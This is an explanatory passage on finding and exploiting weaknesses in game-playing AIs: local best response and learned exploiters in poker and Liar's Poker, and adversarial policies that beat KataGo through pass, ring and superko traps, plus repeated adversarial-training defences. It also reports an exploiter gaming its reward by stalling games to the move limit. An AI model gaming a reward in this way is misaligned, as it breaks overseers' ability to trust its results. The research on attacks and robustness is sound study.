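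Lisý and Bowling used a method they called local best response (LBR) to estimate how exploitable such programs were. When the cards are dealt, LBR gives equal probability to every hand the opponent could hold. After each action by the opponent, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. For example, if the opponent makes a certain raise three times as often with a pair of aces as with a pair of kings, that raise triples the odds of aces against kings. The update is exact because LBR can query the opponent's program for its strategy with every possible hand.

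LBR then values each of its own actions by assuming that nobody will bet again. Let w be its chance of winning against the opponent's likely hands and c the number of chips it must add to call. The value of calling is

w × pot − (1 − w) × c

and folding is worth zero. For a raise of a chips beyond the call, LBR finds the probability f that the opponent folds and its chance w′ of beating the hands that do not fold. The raise is worth

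f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Suppose the pot is 10 chips, there is no bet to call, and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4 chips. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 60% of the time, and LBR wins 25% of the time when called, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips, so LBR bets. This one-step calculation is crude, but LBR plays real hands by the rules, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

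The top three programs in the 2016 competition were very close. Slumbot lost 12 mbb per hand to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and Act1 lost an average of 17 to the other two. Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1, two earlier Alberta programs, and a program that distinguishes every hand but plans for only two bet sizes, the pot and all-in (all remaining chips). The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand. In the rows for the last two rounds, LBR only checked or called until those rounds.

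| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No card abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

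LBR won more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of the four competition programs, so they would have lost less to a best response by folding every hand. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. Most of the losses came from card abstraction, since LBR won nearly as much using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs' abstractions almost always include, as it did using 56 bet sizes.

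The program without card abstraction was instead vulnerable to bet sizes outside its plan. An exact best response limited to the bets in the plan would win only 90 mbb per hand, but LBR won 2,403 when it could use other sizes. Translating unfamiliar bets more gradually reduced the loss only to 1,981.

This program also shows that an exploiter can lose to an exploitable opponent. Using the program's own bet sizes, LBR lost 536 mbb per hand, although a best response would have won 90. LBR's results also depend on when it starts betting. Against Slumbot, LBR with 56 bet sizes won about five times as much when it waited until the last two rounds to bet, because early bets committed chips before it had learned much about the opponent's hand.

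### Learning a best response

LBR needs rules of thumb designed for poker, so Timbers and colleagues developed an exploiter that learns to value positions. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, works like AlphaZero, except that one side always plays the victim's fixed strategy. Before each simulated line of play, the method draws the victim's hidden cards or pieces from their exact probabilities, given the victim's actions so far. Each experiment used about 128 specialised processors to play games and four more to train the network.

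The final version of the paper, from 2022, includes many tests where the correct answer is known. Against players who moved at random, the exploiter recovered 98% of the NashConv in Leduc hold'em, 97% in a four-card version of Goofspiel, and 96% to 99% on four small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. In limit hold'em it recovered 90%, compared with about 65% for LBR. The exploiter also won at least 95% of the possible payoff from rough equilibrium strategies made with ten rounds of CFR+, and recovered about 99% against a player who always calls in no-limit hold'em with reduced bet sizes.

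An exploiter's learning curve can also distinguish between players with nearly equal exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, exploitability, measured in payoff, was 1.01 for an early CFR+ strategy and 1 for always folding, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy.

The results against strong opponents were less clear. The exploiter won 1,259 mbb per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, using only pot-sized and all-in bets. LBR won only 522 and 763 when it could bet or fold in every round, but 4,020 when the researchers made it wait until later rounds to do so. The learned exploiter found less than a third of the weakness that this simple poker-specific method had already revealed. Timbers and colleagues see this as a sign of how much LBR relies on tuning by hand. Their own method has the advantage of working in other games.

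Two Go agents were trained like AlphaZero, and both used 800 visits per move. One learned to predict only the final result of each game, while the other also learned from its own estimates 25 steps ahead. The agent using 25-step estimates won about 77% of its games against the other, an advantage of 207 Elo points. After training, the exploiter won about 40% of its games against the stronger agent and about 20% against the weaker one.

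Timbers and colleagues conclude that the lower-rated agent was less exploitable. However, an exploiter can win up to half its games even against a perfect player, so winning 20% or 40% does not prove that either agent has a weakness. The exploiter may have scored lower against the lower-rated agent because that agent is less exploitable, or only because its own training stopped too soon.

Timbers and colleagues got a much stronger result with a different training schedule. They first trained the exploiter against a victim using one visit per move, then gradually raised this to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%, an exploitability of at least 0.8 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. During its own search, the exploiter predicted the victim's moves from the victim's policy network alone, although the victim used its full search in the actual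 games.

### Winning more from weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may win very little from a flawed opponent. One way to win more is to model the opponent and play a best response to the model. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm builds the model by adjusting an equilibrium strategy to match how often the opponent takes each action. But a best response to a model can be very exploitable, especially if the model is wrong or the opponent changes strategy.

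The restricted Nash response, introduced in 2007, limits this risk. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. When p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. For values in between, the strategy exploits the predicted mistakes while limiting its losses against an opponent who makes none.

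Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent seems to always throw rock. Always throwing paper would win 1 per round against that opponent, but the strategy's exploitability is also 1. With p at 0.5, the restricted Nash response throws paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. It wins 0.67 per round on average against the rock player and loses at most 0.33 per round on average against any opponent. Throwing paper in half the rounds and playing at random in the rest wins only 0.5 against the rock player and has an exploitability of 0.5. In this example, nobody can profit from the rock player on average without becoming exploitable, because the only unexploitable strategy is to throw each shape equally often, which breaks even against every opponent.

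Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built an agent that checks the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and records how often its opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a frequency as a mistake only when the data clearly distinguish it from the equilibrium frequency, and then models the smallest mistake consistent with those data. It computes restricted responses at different values of p, calculates the exact exploitability of each, and uses a strategy only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget, which was 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em. If the model is wrong, the agent may win less, but its expected loss per hand stays within the budget.

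Li and Huang tested the agent against 24 flawed opponents in 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em. The table shows how much each method won beyond the game value late in the match, and the exploitability of its riskiest strategy, both in chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
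| Restricted responses with a budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The mixture won about as much as the budgeted agent but was more than 13 times as exploitable. Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that changed their play to exploit it, including one that computed a new best response whenever the agent changed strategy. Without the budget, the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand to this opponent. With the budget, its expected loss on its worst hand was 0.063. Li and Huang found no violation of the limit in 36,000 test hands across three small games.

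The agent's caution also makes it slow to exploit small mistakes spread over many decisions. Within 800 hands, it moved away from equilibrium against only one of 12 such opponents, and within 5,000 hands it did so against seven. A larger obstacle is that every check requires computing an exact best response, which takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em but took 76 processor-days in limit hold'em. LBR and trained exploiters cannot replace this computation in larger games, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability, and enforcing a safety limit requires an upper bound.

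### Solly and Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, a 2025 agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player receives a private string of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or raise it once. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct, and otherwise pays each opponent one unit. Solly learned through regularised self-play on reduced versions with three or five digits per hand.

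Solly's developers trained their exploiters with a standard reinforcement-learning method called a deep Q-network, for a million steps of play each. The exploiters revealed a clear weakness in the two-player game with three digits per hand, where Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against them and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Solly also won 48% of 100 hands against experienced human players and lost 4 units, with a standard error of 10, but that was too few hands to show which side was better.

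The researchers also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large, but it scored no higher. This suggests that network size was not the limit. Another training method might still have produced a better result, since the Go exploiter of Timbers and colleagues improved greatly when only its training schedule changed. Solly's exploiters also did not use search, nor did they use Solly's move probabilities to work out which digits it was likely to hold.

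In the three-player game, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly. Its average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly to about 0.25 against later ones, and were similar in all three positions. A player could still gain by deviating from Solly's strategy, so three copies of Solly are not in equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium would protect a player less here than in a two-player game, because it does not guarantee the player's result when both opponents change their strategies.

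Some language models also finished ahead of Solly in the two-player game when the researchers showed them the probabilities Solly would give each move in their position. The paper reports no exploiter results for the larger two-player game with five digits per hand. Solly won 55% of 100 hands against human players in that version, gaining 10 units with a standard error of 10.

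## Go: how weak players were trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is the best-known target of a trained exploiter. Many professionals use it for practice and analysis. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained two exploiters against it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), both of which lost to a novice human player. One exploiter won almost every game when KataGo played without search, and the other won almost every game even when KataGo played at superhuman settings.

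In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group is removed from the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only they surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second, and the half point prevents draws.

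### KataGo's strength

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. Training it had taken about 57 million games and at least 15,881 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 GPU running for a day).

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of Elo comparisons. They started with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it about 400 points above that player's rating of 3,845. They then used results between programs to estimate KataGo's rating relative to ELF OpenGo's. Without search, KataGo rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. It passed the best humans at around 128 visits per move and reached about 4,500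 at 512 visits. These figures assume that rating differences add up from one opponent to the next, which is not true when results are cyclic.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

The exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers did not use the victim's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. But like anyone who downloads KataGo, they could run a copy of the network on any position and see its move probabilities and win estimates.

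A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone would not have shown that KataGo had a weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation the exploiter needed, and looked for an exploiter that lost to players KataGo could beat.

They trained the exploiter on games against the victim, using only the exploiter's own turns as examples so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. Its network started from random weights, which encouraged it to try unusual strategies, and needed only about a fiftieth of the computation per position that KataGo's did. Its search differed from ordinary self-play search mainly in how it treated the opponent. Each simulated line of play went as follows:

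1. On the exploiter's turn, follow the move c with the largest value of V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)). V(c) is the average estimated result after that move, π(c) is the probability the exploiter's network gives it, and α is a constant. N and n(c) count how often the search has examined the current position and the move, so the second term favours moves it has tried less.
2. On the victim's turn, draw a move at random from the probabilities given by the victim's network.
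3. On reaching a new position, estimate its value and update the averages along the line. Unfinished positions where the victim is to move do not count towards N, n(c) or the averages.

Suppose a move wins if the opponent gives one particular weak reply and loses otherwise. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so it eventually rejects the move. The exploiter's search uses the victim's network to predict the reply. If that network gives the weak reply a probability of 90%, the search values the move at about a 90% chance of winning, so it can find traps that would fail against a good player.

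Like Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter, this exploiter predicts the victim's moves from the victim's network alone, even when the victim searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search on each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues used the network-only version for training and gave the exploiter 600 visits.

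An exploiter with random weights would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against older networks published by KataGo's developers. They switched to a stronger opponent whenever the exploiter won more than half its games. The second exploiter went through 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later networks without search, and the rest used the final network with increasing numbers of visits, up to 131,072. From two visits onwards, the exploiter had to win 75% of its games to advance. It could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict details such as who ends up owning each point on the board.

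### The pass attack

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's. *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, explains that the exploiter claims one corner of the board and scatters weak stones through the rest. KataGo surrounds these stones and could easily capture most of them, but it passes too early. The exploiter then passes too, which ends the game.

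The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board automatically. Under these rules, uncaptured stones generally stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. The exploiter therefore scored its corner, while KataGo got nothing for much of the area it seemed to control. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last stone in each game, its network estimated that it had a more than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted an average margin of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

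Even a program that played random legal moves could win this way, beating an earlier KataGo network in every game when KataGo played without search. The trained exploiter's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits of search. Simulating KataGo's search accurately raised the exploiter's win rate at eight visits to 88%, but it still won only 8% of games at 16 visits and none at 32.

Many Go players thought the rules made the result meaningless. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, they pointed out that human players would agree the scattered stones were dead and remove them, so KataGo would win. Some suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules, but its training covered many rulesets, and the network receives the current rules as an input. Wu estimated that between a few percent and 20% of the training data used the ruleset in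 these matches or close variants. The researchers had also switched off the settings that make KataGo pass earlier against humans.

KataGo's training rules automatically removed some hopeless stones, but only from territory that the opponent could never break into, even if its owner kept passing. KataGo's areas in the published examples did not meet that condition, and one critic withdrew his objection after checking. A little search by KataGo also showed that passing would lose under the same rules, so the mistake came from the network. Another commenter reasonably argued that this hardly matters in practice, because the network is meant to suggest moves for the search to check.

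Wang and colleagues stopped the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The modified KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first exploiter, and 46% of its games against the unmodified version without search. The rule also made KataGo vulnerable in seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses their stones, so both players should pass. Another exploiter learned to set up such standoffs and beat the modified KataGo, but lost to the original.

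### The cyclic attack

The researchers trained a second exploiter from scratch with the passing rule in place. It learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones, a strategy that also worked without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
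| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays black equally often, a win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. The result at ten million visits is less certain because it comes from 50 games, which are consistent with a true win rate from about 58% to 83%.

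Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's total, but only a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's. Each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much in the later stages. An earlier version of the exploiter, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the modified program at 4,096 visits.

*Game analysis*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one win against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The exploiter, an earlier version playing white, started so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20, the exploiter began building a small square of four stones in an area that KataGo later controlled. The square looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually enclosed it.

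From move 74, the exploiter began to surround the stones that enclosed the square. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to join those stones into a ring, with the exploiter's stones both inside and outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, and the exploiter captured the ring and won by 83.5 points. The attack needs room, and the exploiter won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

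KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game and collapsed only near the end, often just one move before the capture. Its search therefore eventually detected the danger, but usually too late to save the stones. In one game, at 4,096 visits, the estimate fell from 91% to under 1% between two consecutive turns. It then rose above 99%, fell below 1%, returned to 99% and fell again, all within 20 moves. The exploiter captured the ring on the next move. The exploiter's estimates changed much more slowly.

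At first, the exploiter profited from various mistakes KataGo made in counting liberties. By about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups, most of them not rings, by surrounding them with single stones that KataGo could capture. This worked when KataGo played without search but almost never when it used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the exploiter relied mainly on trapping rings, and towards the end of training it learned to set traps that took more moves to close.

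Different KataGo networks had different weaknesses. The final exploiter did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but poorly against a much earlier and weaker one. The researchers suggest that the early network often survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones.

### Why the network misjudges rings

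Wu's explanation, which he gave in the comments on the 2023 LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, is that KataGo may count the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which most steps combine information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding new liberties along the way. This works for a chain that branches but never meets itself. On a ring, the total can return to where it started and go round again. If a ring had eight liberties and the network counted them twice, it would treat the ring as though it had 16 and was in no danger.

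Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common enough for the network to learn them separately. Wu thought that large rings whose safety was in doubt occurred in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. A counting method that failed on them would still be right in over 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation that the network's structure and the lack of examples together cause the mistake.

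Small changes to a position show that the ring itself affects the network's judgment. Wu found that breaking the ring usually corrected the misjudgment, even when the group inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone, which left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many KataGo networks then evaluated the position very differently. Most of the difference inside the network appeared in a few channels of its 26th layer, though the error may begin earlier.

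The evidence for the double-counting explanation is less direct. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, from the same project, a program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network was also vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the root cause. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that people were not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. As another possible reason, he said that players' rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones can fail when a group forms a ring. Both explanations depend on rings being rare in training.

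### Beating KataGo but losing to beginners

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, played the cyclic exploiter twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass exploiter by more than 250 points in both games, according to *Human games* on the project's website. The researchers put the cyclic exploiter on the KGS Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

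The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the exploiter, so the results form a cycle. If the exploiter were simply better at Go than KataGo, it would have beaten the amateurs too. Wang and colleagues think this challenges the spinning-top hypothesis's claim that cycles become rare at high levels of skill.

When the exploiter played humans, its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs, which must have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers doubted that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the exploiter transferred poorly even between KataGo's networks. It also plays bad opening moves by ordinary standards and gives away most of the board to set its trap.

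### Whether more search would help

To see how much extra search would help KataGo, a Go expert on the team chose ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier version of the exploiter while playing with 1,600 visits. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win the game. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

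More search therefore makes KataGo harder to exploit, but an exploiter trained against more search learned to set traps that take deeper search to detect. The researchers compared 25 wins by the earlier version of the exploiter with 25 by the final version, all against KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves beforehand in the earlier version's wins and 8.4 moves beforehand in the final version's.

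Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last move where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five. These games may be harder than average, since KataGo had already lost them with a lot of search. A billion visits is about 100 times what programs use in typical tournaments against each other, and even ten million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search is a useful partial defence, but no practical amount would remove this weakness.

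More search did not help the exploiter either. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own.

### Other programs and human players

The researchers also tested the exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, all by capturing rings. Its search still simulated KataGo as the opponent, so it often predicted the wrong replies. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers noted that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would imply a rating of about 3,250, enough for the top 250. The exploiter had that win rate against ELF OpenGo but lost to a novice.

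Despite these low win rates, the other programs also misjudge rings badly, as Wu found by testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on individual positions. The exploiter had learned how to lead KataGo into forming a ring, and other programs may not respond to the same moves in the same way. A human can adjust the plan during the game.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, learned the strategy by studying the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as about 70%. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never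 lose to anyone.

Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have used the strategy successfully against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. It still requires skill, because the attacker has to keep the inner group useful, surround the ring without prompting the program to defend it, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

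Pelrine's games also bear on whether the exploiter's access to KataGo was unfair. During training, the exploiter could query a copy of KataGo about millions of positions, which no human can do when preparing to play a professional. But Pelrine could not consult his opponents' networks during his games, and one opponent, JBXKata005, was a customised program that the team had not trained against. Once the weakness had been found, using a copy of KataGo and a large amount of computation, a player needed only knowledge of the strategy and good Go skills to exploit it. Somebody could therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

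### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* cited these human victories to argue that a program cannot be superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat it. Critics in the comments called this misleading because the players were using a strategy that a computer had found with a large amount of computation, roughly 7% to 14% of what went into KataGo.

The author compared this to chess players who prepare with a computer. A player who learns a winning idea that way and uses it unaided in a game gets the credit. A critic replied that it would be borderline whether someone had really beaten Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, if they had found a way to do it by querying a simulation of him millions of times. KataGo had a weakness that a generally weak player could exploit, and the author did not expect Carlsen to have one.

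Both sides largely accepted the match results, and their disagreement depends on what "superhuman" means. KataGo at 4,096 visits is almost certainly superhuman if the word refers to playing strength, meaning that the program beats the best humans in ordinary games. The versions Pelrine played were not superhuman if the word means that no human can reliably beat the program, which is closer to a standard of exploitability.

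KataGo was also at a disadvantage because its network stayed the same while its opponents studied it. A human professional who lost a large ring of stones in one game would watch for the trick in the next, but KataGo could change only through further training. In December 2022, Wu began adding positions with rings to its self-play games.

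## Go: three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu added ring positions that imitated the cyclic exploiter's attack, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from them. Later additions, based on ring positions that online players had found, raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After several hundred million more training steps, the original exploiter's win rate fell sharply. Wang and colleagues then resumed the exploiter's training against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the exploiter won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

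Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks and tried two others: nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Each defended program did well against the original exploiter but often lost to at least one exploiter trained against it. Go had looked like a favourable case for a defence because an opponent can only choose among legal moves, the programs are far stronger than any human, and the cyclic attack is simple enough that a novice can learn to stop it.

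### Three definitions of robustness

Every Go program presumably loses to a perfect player, so exploitability alone cannot show whether a repair helps in practice. Tseng and colleagues therefore used three other standards.

Their first standard is human robustness, which means that a program makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can hand some of the program's moves to a person with ordinary skill at Go. The program fails if that person would consistently and intentionally win games that the program loses. The observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person does not have to predict where the program will go wrong, but must still find the right move without hindsight. The word "intentionally" excludes wins that come from lucky habits, such as some beginners' habit of capturing stones that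 are already dead, which wastes moves but might happen to stop a cyclic attack.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of its games against the victim while using no more computation per move than the victim does. Dividing this by the computation used to train the victim gives a relative figure. An attacker could always repeat the victim's training and win half the games against it, so a 50% win rate never requires more than 100% of the victim's training computation. An experiment can only give an upper bound on robustness, because an attack that needs less computation may exist.

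Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. The researchers tested each victim against an exploiter and against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits, then compared the results. If the victim needs more search to beat the exploiter than to beat the copy, extra search is a poor defence against that exploiter.

### Training on set positions

Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. These networks had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training with ring positions as the May 2023 network, measured by the amount of training data. Both are superhuman at 64 visits.

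| KataGo network | Exploiter | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate | Exploiter's training cost relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no ring positions) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
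| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier exploiter that the researchers started from. The first row shows 10% rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported because it uses a newer, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The gift exploiter found a weakness that does not involve rings. The researchers started it from an early version of the cyclic exploiter that had not yet learned to trap rings, so that it would explore other strategies. It learned to set up positions where KataGo adds a stone to one of its own and the exploiter then captures both. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The exploiter arranges the board so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo cannot recapture.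 KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, giving away the two stones would not have helped KataGo.

During training, the gift exploiter learned to prolong fights until many games reached the move limit, at which point the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which reduced the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than the heaviest normal defeat, and the share fell to zero.

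The other new exploiters still attacked rings. The continuous exploiter got its name because the researchers kept switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and the researchers suspected that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift and continuous exploiters to the training data. By May, the continuous exploiter was winning 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, and the gift exploiter won none of 200 at 512 visits.

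The researchers then took the exploiter that had won 47% against the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. It learned to capture a larger, oblong ring, so it is called the big exploiter. This took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo. The exploiter's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because further training had come to require a lot of compute.

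Pelrine tried to copy these attacks against the December 2023 network, again without computer help during the games. He won on his third attempt with the big exploiter's strategy, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous exploiter's strategy at 512 visits. He could make the gift attack work at one visit but not at 256 or 512.

The gift attack probably fails against deeper search because the danger is only a few moves away. The attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to offer the stones, but not enough to find what happens next. A cyclic attack doesn't have this limit, because the attacker can set a longer trap.

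The latest known test of a KataGo network against an exploiter trained to beat it used the May 2024 network. KataGo's developers began releasing larger, stronger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering, so their results do not show whether the larger networks have the same weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

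KataGo's developer had blocked each known attack, but new ones kept appearing. Tseng and colleagues automated this process to see whether enough repetitions would exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic exploiter, then ran nine rounds, each with two steps:

1. Train the victim further, with 82% of its games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter. Stop when its win rate against the exploiter levels off.
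2. Freeze the new victim and train the exploiter against it, raising the victim's visits as the exploiter improves. Stop when the exploiter wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computing budget.

The 18% share was far larger than the few tenths of a percent in KataGo's own training. The self-play games were meant to preserve ordinary playing strength. In trial runs, using less self-play often made the program weaker, while using much more slowed its progress in learning to beat the exploiter. After nine rounds, the final victim had an estimated Elo rating of 5,017 at 4,096 visits, 107 points below the original network but still well above any human.

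Each victim quickly learned to beat the latest exploiter in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. It remained vulnerable at four visits. Each victim could also beat all the earlier exploiters, probably because its training data included games from every previous round.

Every new exploiter still won by capturing a ring, but the details varied. In the second round, the exploiter's group inside the ring was very large, while in the fourth to sixth rounds it was small. The exploiters of the seventh and eighth rounds added kos, points where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The last exploiter built a small diamond. These changes make little difference to a human defender, who can capture the inner group before it helps to capture the ring. The victims seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring attack but not this general defence.

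The researchers also trained two exploiters against the final victim, without access to the earlier victims. The atari exploiter began from the version that had not yet learned to trap rings. It left many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. The stalling exploiter began from the original cyclic exploiter and passed on its first few turns. The table shows how often each opponent beat the final victim. A dash means the paper does not give the figure.

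| Opponent | Victim at 512 visits | Victim at 4,096 visits | Victim at 65,536 visits | Opponent's training cost relative to the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari exploiter | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Stalling exploiter | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Original KataGo, with as many visits as the victim | – | 66% | – | 77% |

The atari exploiter led the victim to build a ring containing several bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. If the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the player can connect at the other, so the joint usually keeps the stones together. The exploiter surrounded the ring and then threatened to cut a joint. The victim connected it as usual, a normally good habit that here allowed the exploiter to capture the whole ring on the next move. The victim could have saved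 the ring by capturing one of the many stones the exploiter had left in atari.

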